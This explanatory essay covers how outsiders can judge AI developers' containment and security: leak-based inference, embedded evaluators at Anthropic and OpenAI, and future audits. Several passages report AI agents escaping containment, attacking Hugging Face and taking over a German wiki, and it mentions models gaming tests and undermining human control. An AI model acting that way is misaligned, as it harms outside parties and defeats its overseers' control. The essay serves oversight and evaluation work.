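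In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past containment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a huge number of tests, which makes one breach less surprising. But Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, so the breach did not become public merely because OpenAI was unusually candid. OpenAI's response also counts against it, because another agent escaped in September, after the company had announced stronger controls.

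This evidence supports a much stronger conclusion than the leak does. OpenAI's containment was inadequate for the agents it was testing in the summer of 2026, and its first round of repairs did not solve the problem. The evidence does not show that OpenAI's containment was worse than that of every developer with no known breach, since some may have run fewer tests.

### Why small lapses still deserve attention

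The best reason to take leaks seriously is the risk that a model's weights will be stolen. Weights are files, and a company protects them with access rules, storage settings, secret keys and staff who follow procedures. A leak of any confidential file may reveal a weakness in one of these protections, so it is usually better evidence about the security of the weights than about containment.

Suppose 60 per cent of developers with weak security leak code in a year, but only 20 per cent of those with sound security do. An outsider who had put the chance of weak security at 10 per cent should then raise it to 25 per cent after a leak. The strength of the evidence from a real leak depends on how it happened. xAI left an exposed key active for almost two months after a warning, which revealed a problem with cancelling stolen credentials. That problem could also matter if someone stole a key to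 the model weights. A debugging file left in a public release is weaker evidence, because a company can protect its weights with entirely separate systems.

A leak is more informative when it follows a promised fix. The second leak in the earlier calculation added nothing because nobody had repaired the release process. If the same fault returned within a year of a promised fix at 15 per cent of developers with weak containment and 5 per cent of those with sound containment, a repeat would raise the estimated chance of weak containment from 14 to 33 per cent. In March 2026 Anthropic promised measures to prevent another leak, so one more of the same kind would count more heavily against the company than the earlier ones.

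A careful organisation can also use a small lapse as a warning. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public AI models. Two months later, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had mistakenly exposed. METR (2026) believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. That was the right response, because METR tests AI developers' models and so holds secrets that attackers would want. But specialists in AI risk make such mistakes too, which is a reason not to treat a single one as proof of carelessness.

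### METR at Anthropic

Someone inside the company can inspect the safeguards directly instead of inferring their condition from leaks. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it now does embedded work at OpenAI, but the argument fits the known warnings, such as the agents' notes and the compromised server, which appeared during training and internal tests.

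In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues.

METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of the company's August risk report, still fell under earlier terms that allowed Anthropic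 to block publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

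Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

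METR learned things from a private version of Anthropic's risk report that no outsider could have worked out from the company's public mistakes. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company considered it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above two. After reading that version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

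### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is more limited. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations each study an agreed subject and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it can see | What it can publish |
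|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and records of behaviour that monitors flagged | Two reports on whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| METR | Versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with training, test and monitoring records | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected alignment tests | A report on released models only |
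| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.)

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

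Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the six-week pilot does not give Transluce access comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. That restriction leaves a serious gap, because agents under development carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has influence over the company. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and it accepts no payment from OpenAI.

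Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to its employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

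The restriction on conversations with staff could matter a great deal. Some OpenAI employees reportedly knew for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki, but the company did not tell the public. An assessor who could read internal messages and talk freely to staff would have been much more likely to learn of it. METR's access to monitoring records might reveal similar behaviour, but only if it happened in the training run METR is studying and the monitors recorded it.

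### How much to trust an assessor

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

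METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR can be independent. In May it called the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it questioned the company's position on the early warning threshold. The objection about authority remains, because Anthropic could still end METR's access after an embarrassing report, and METR couldn't force the company to fix anything.

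Funding is another problem, because an assessor that depends on a developer's money has a reason to keep that developer happy. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there is no settled way to pay for this work, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

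Comparing developers also requires assessors to ask each of them the same questions. METR tried something close to this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the same four weeks at all four companies, so it is a fairer basis for comparison than their leaks. But an assessment of agents used inside a company can easily miss a breach in a supplier's tests, such as the one involving Claude in January.

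A favourable report is more reassuring when the assessor would probably have found any problem that existed. Suppose again that a developer has a 10 per cent chance of weak containment, and that assessors wrongly report a problem at 10 per cent of sound developers. If assessors would detect 80 per cent of real weaknesses, a favourable report lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If restricted access lets them detect only 40 per cent, it lowers the chance to about 7 per cent, which is no more reassuring than a year without a source code leak. An unfavourable report would raise the chance to 47 per cent in the first case and 31 per cent in the second.

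### Audits from 2028

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. Companies won't be able to cancel these audits if they dislike the results, as they can under the current arrangements.

Annual audits may be too slow to catch a developing problem. About six weeks passed between the first signs that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet and the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who arrived in December could investigate why staff had restarted the tests, but not prevent the attack. Embedded assessors have a better chance of noticing a problem in time, if they have access to the right systems.

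The value of an audit will also depend on what auditors examine and how much they publish. An auditor could confirm from written policies that a developer has rules for isolating its test environments, but would have to inspect those environments to find an open internet connection. The public would learn little from a certificate that did not specify which systems the auditor had inspected.

Auditors will also need reliable methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people talk about "auditing" AI developers as if the science were more advanced than it is. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a test because its training taught it to game the test. Auditors can already check whether a test machine is connected to the internet or whether a company made a repair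 it promised, but they can't yet check with the same confidence how a model would behave if it found a way out of the test machine.
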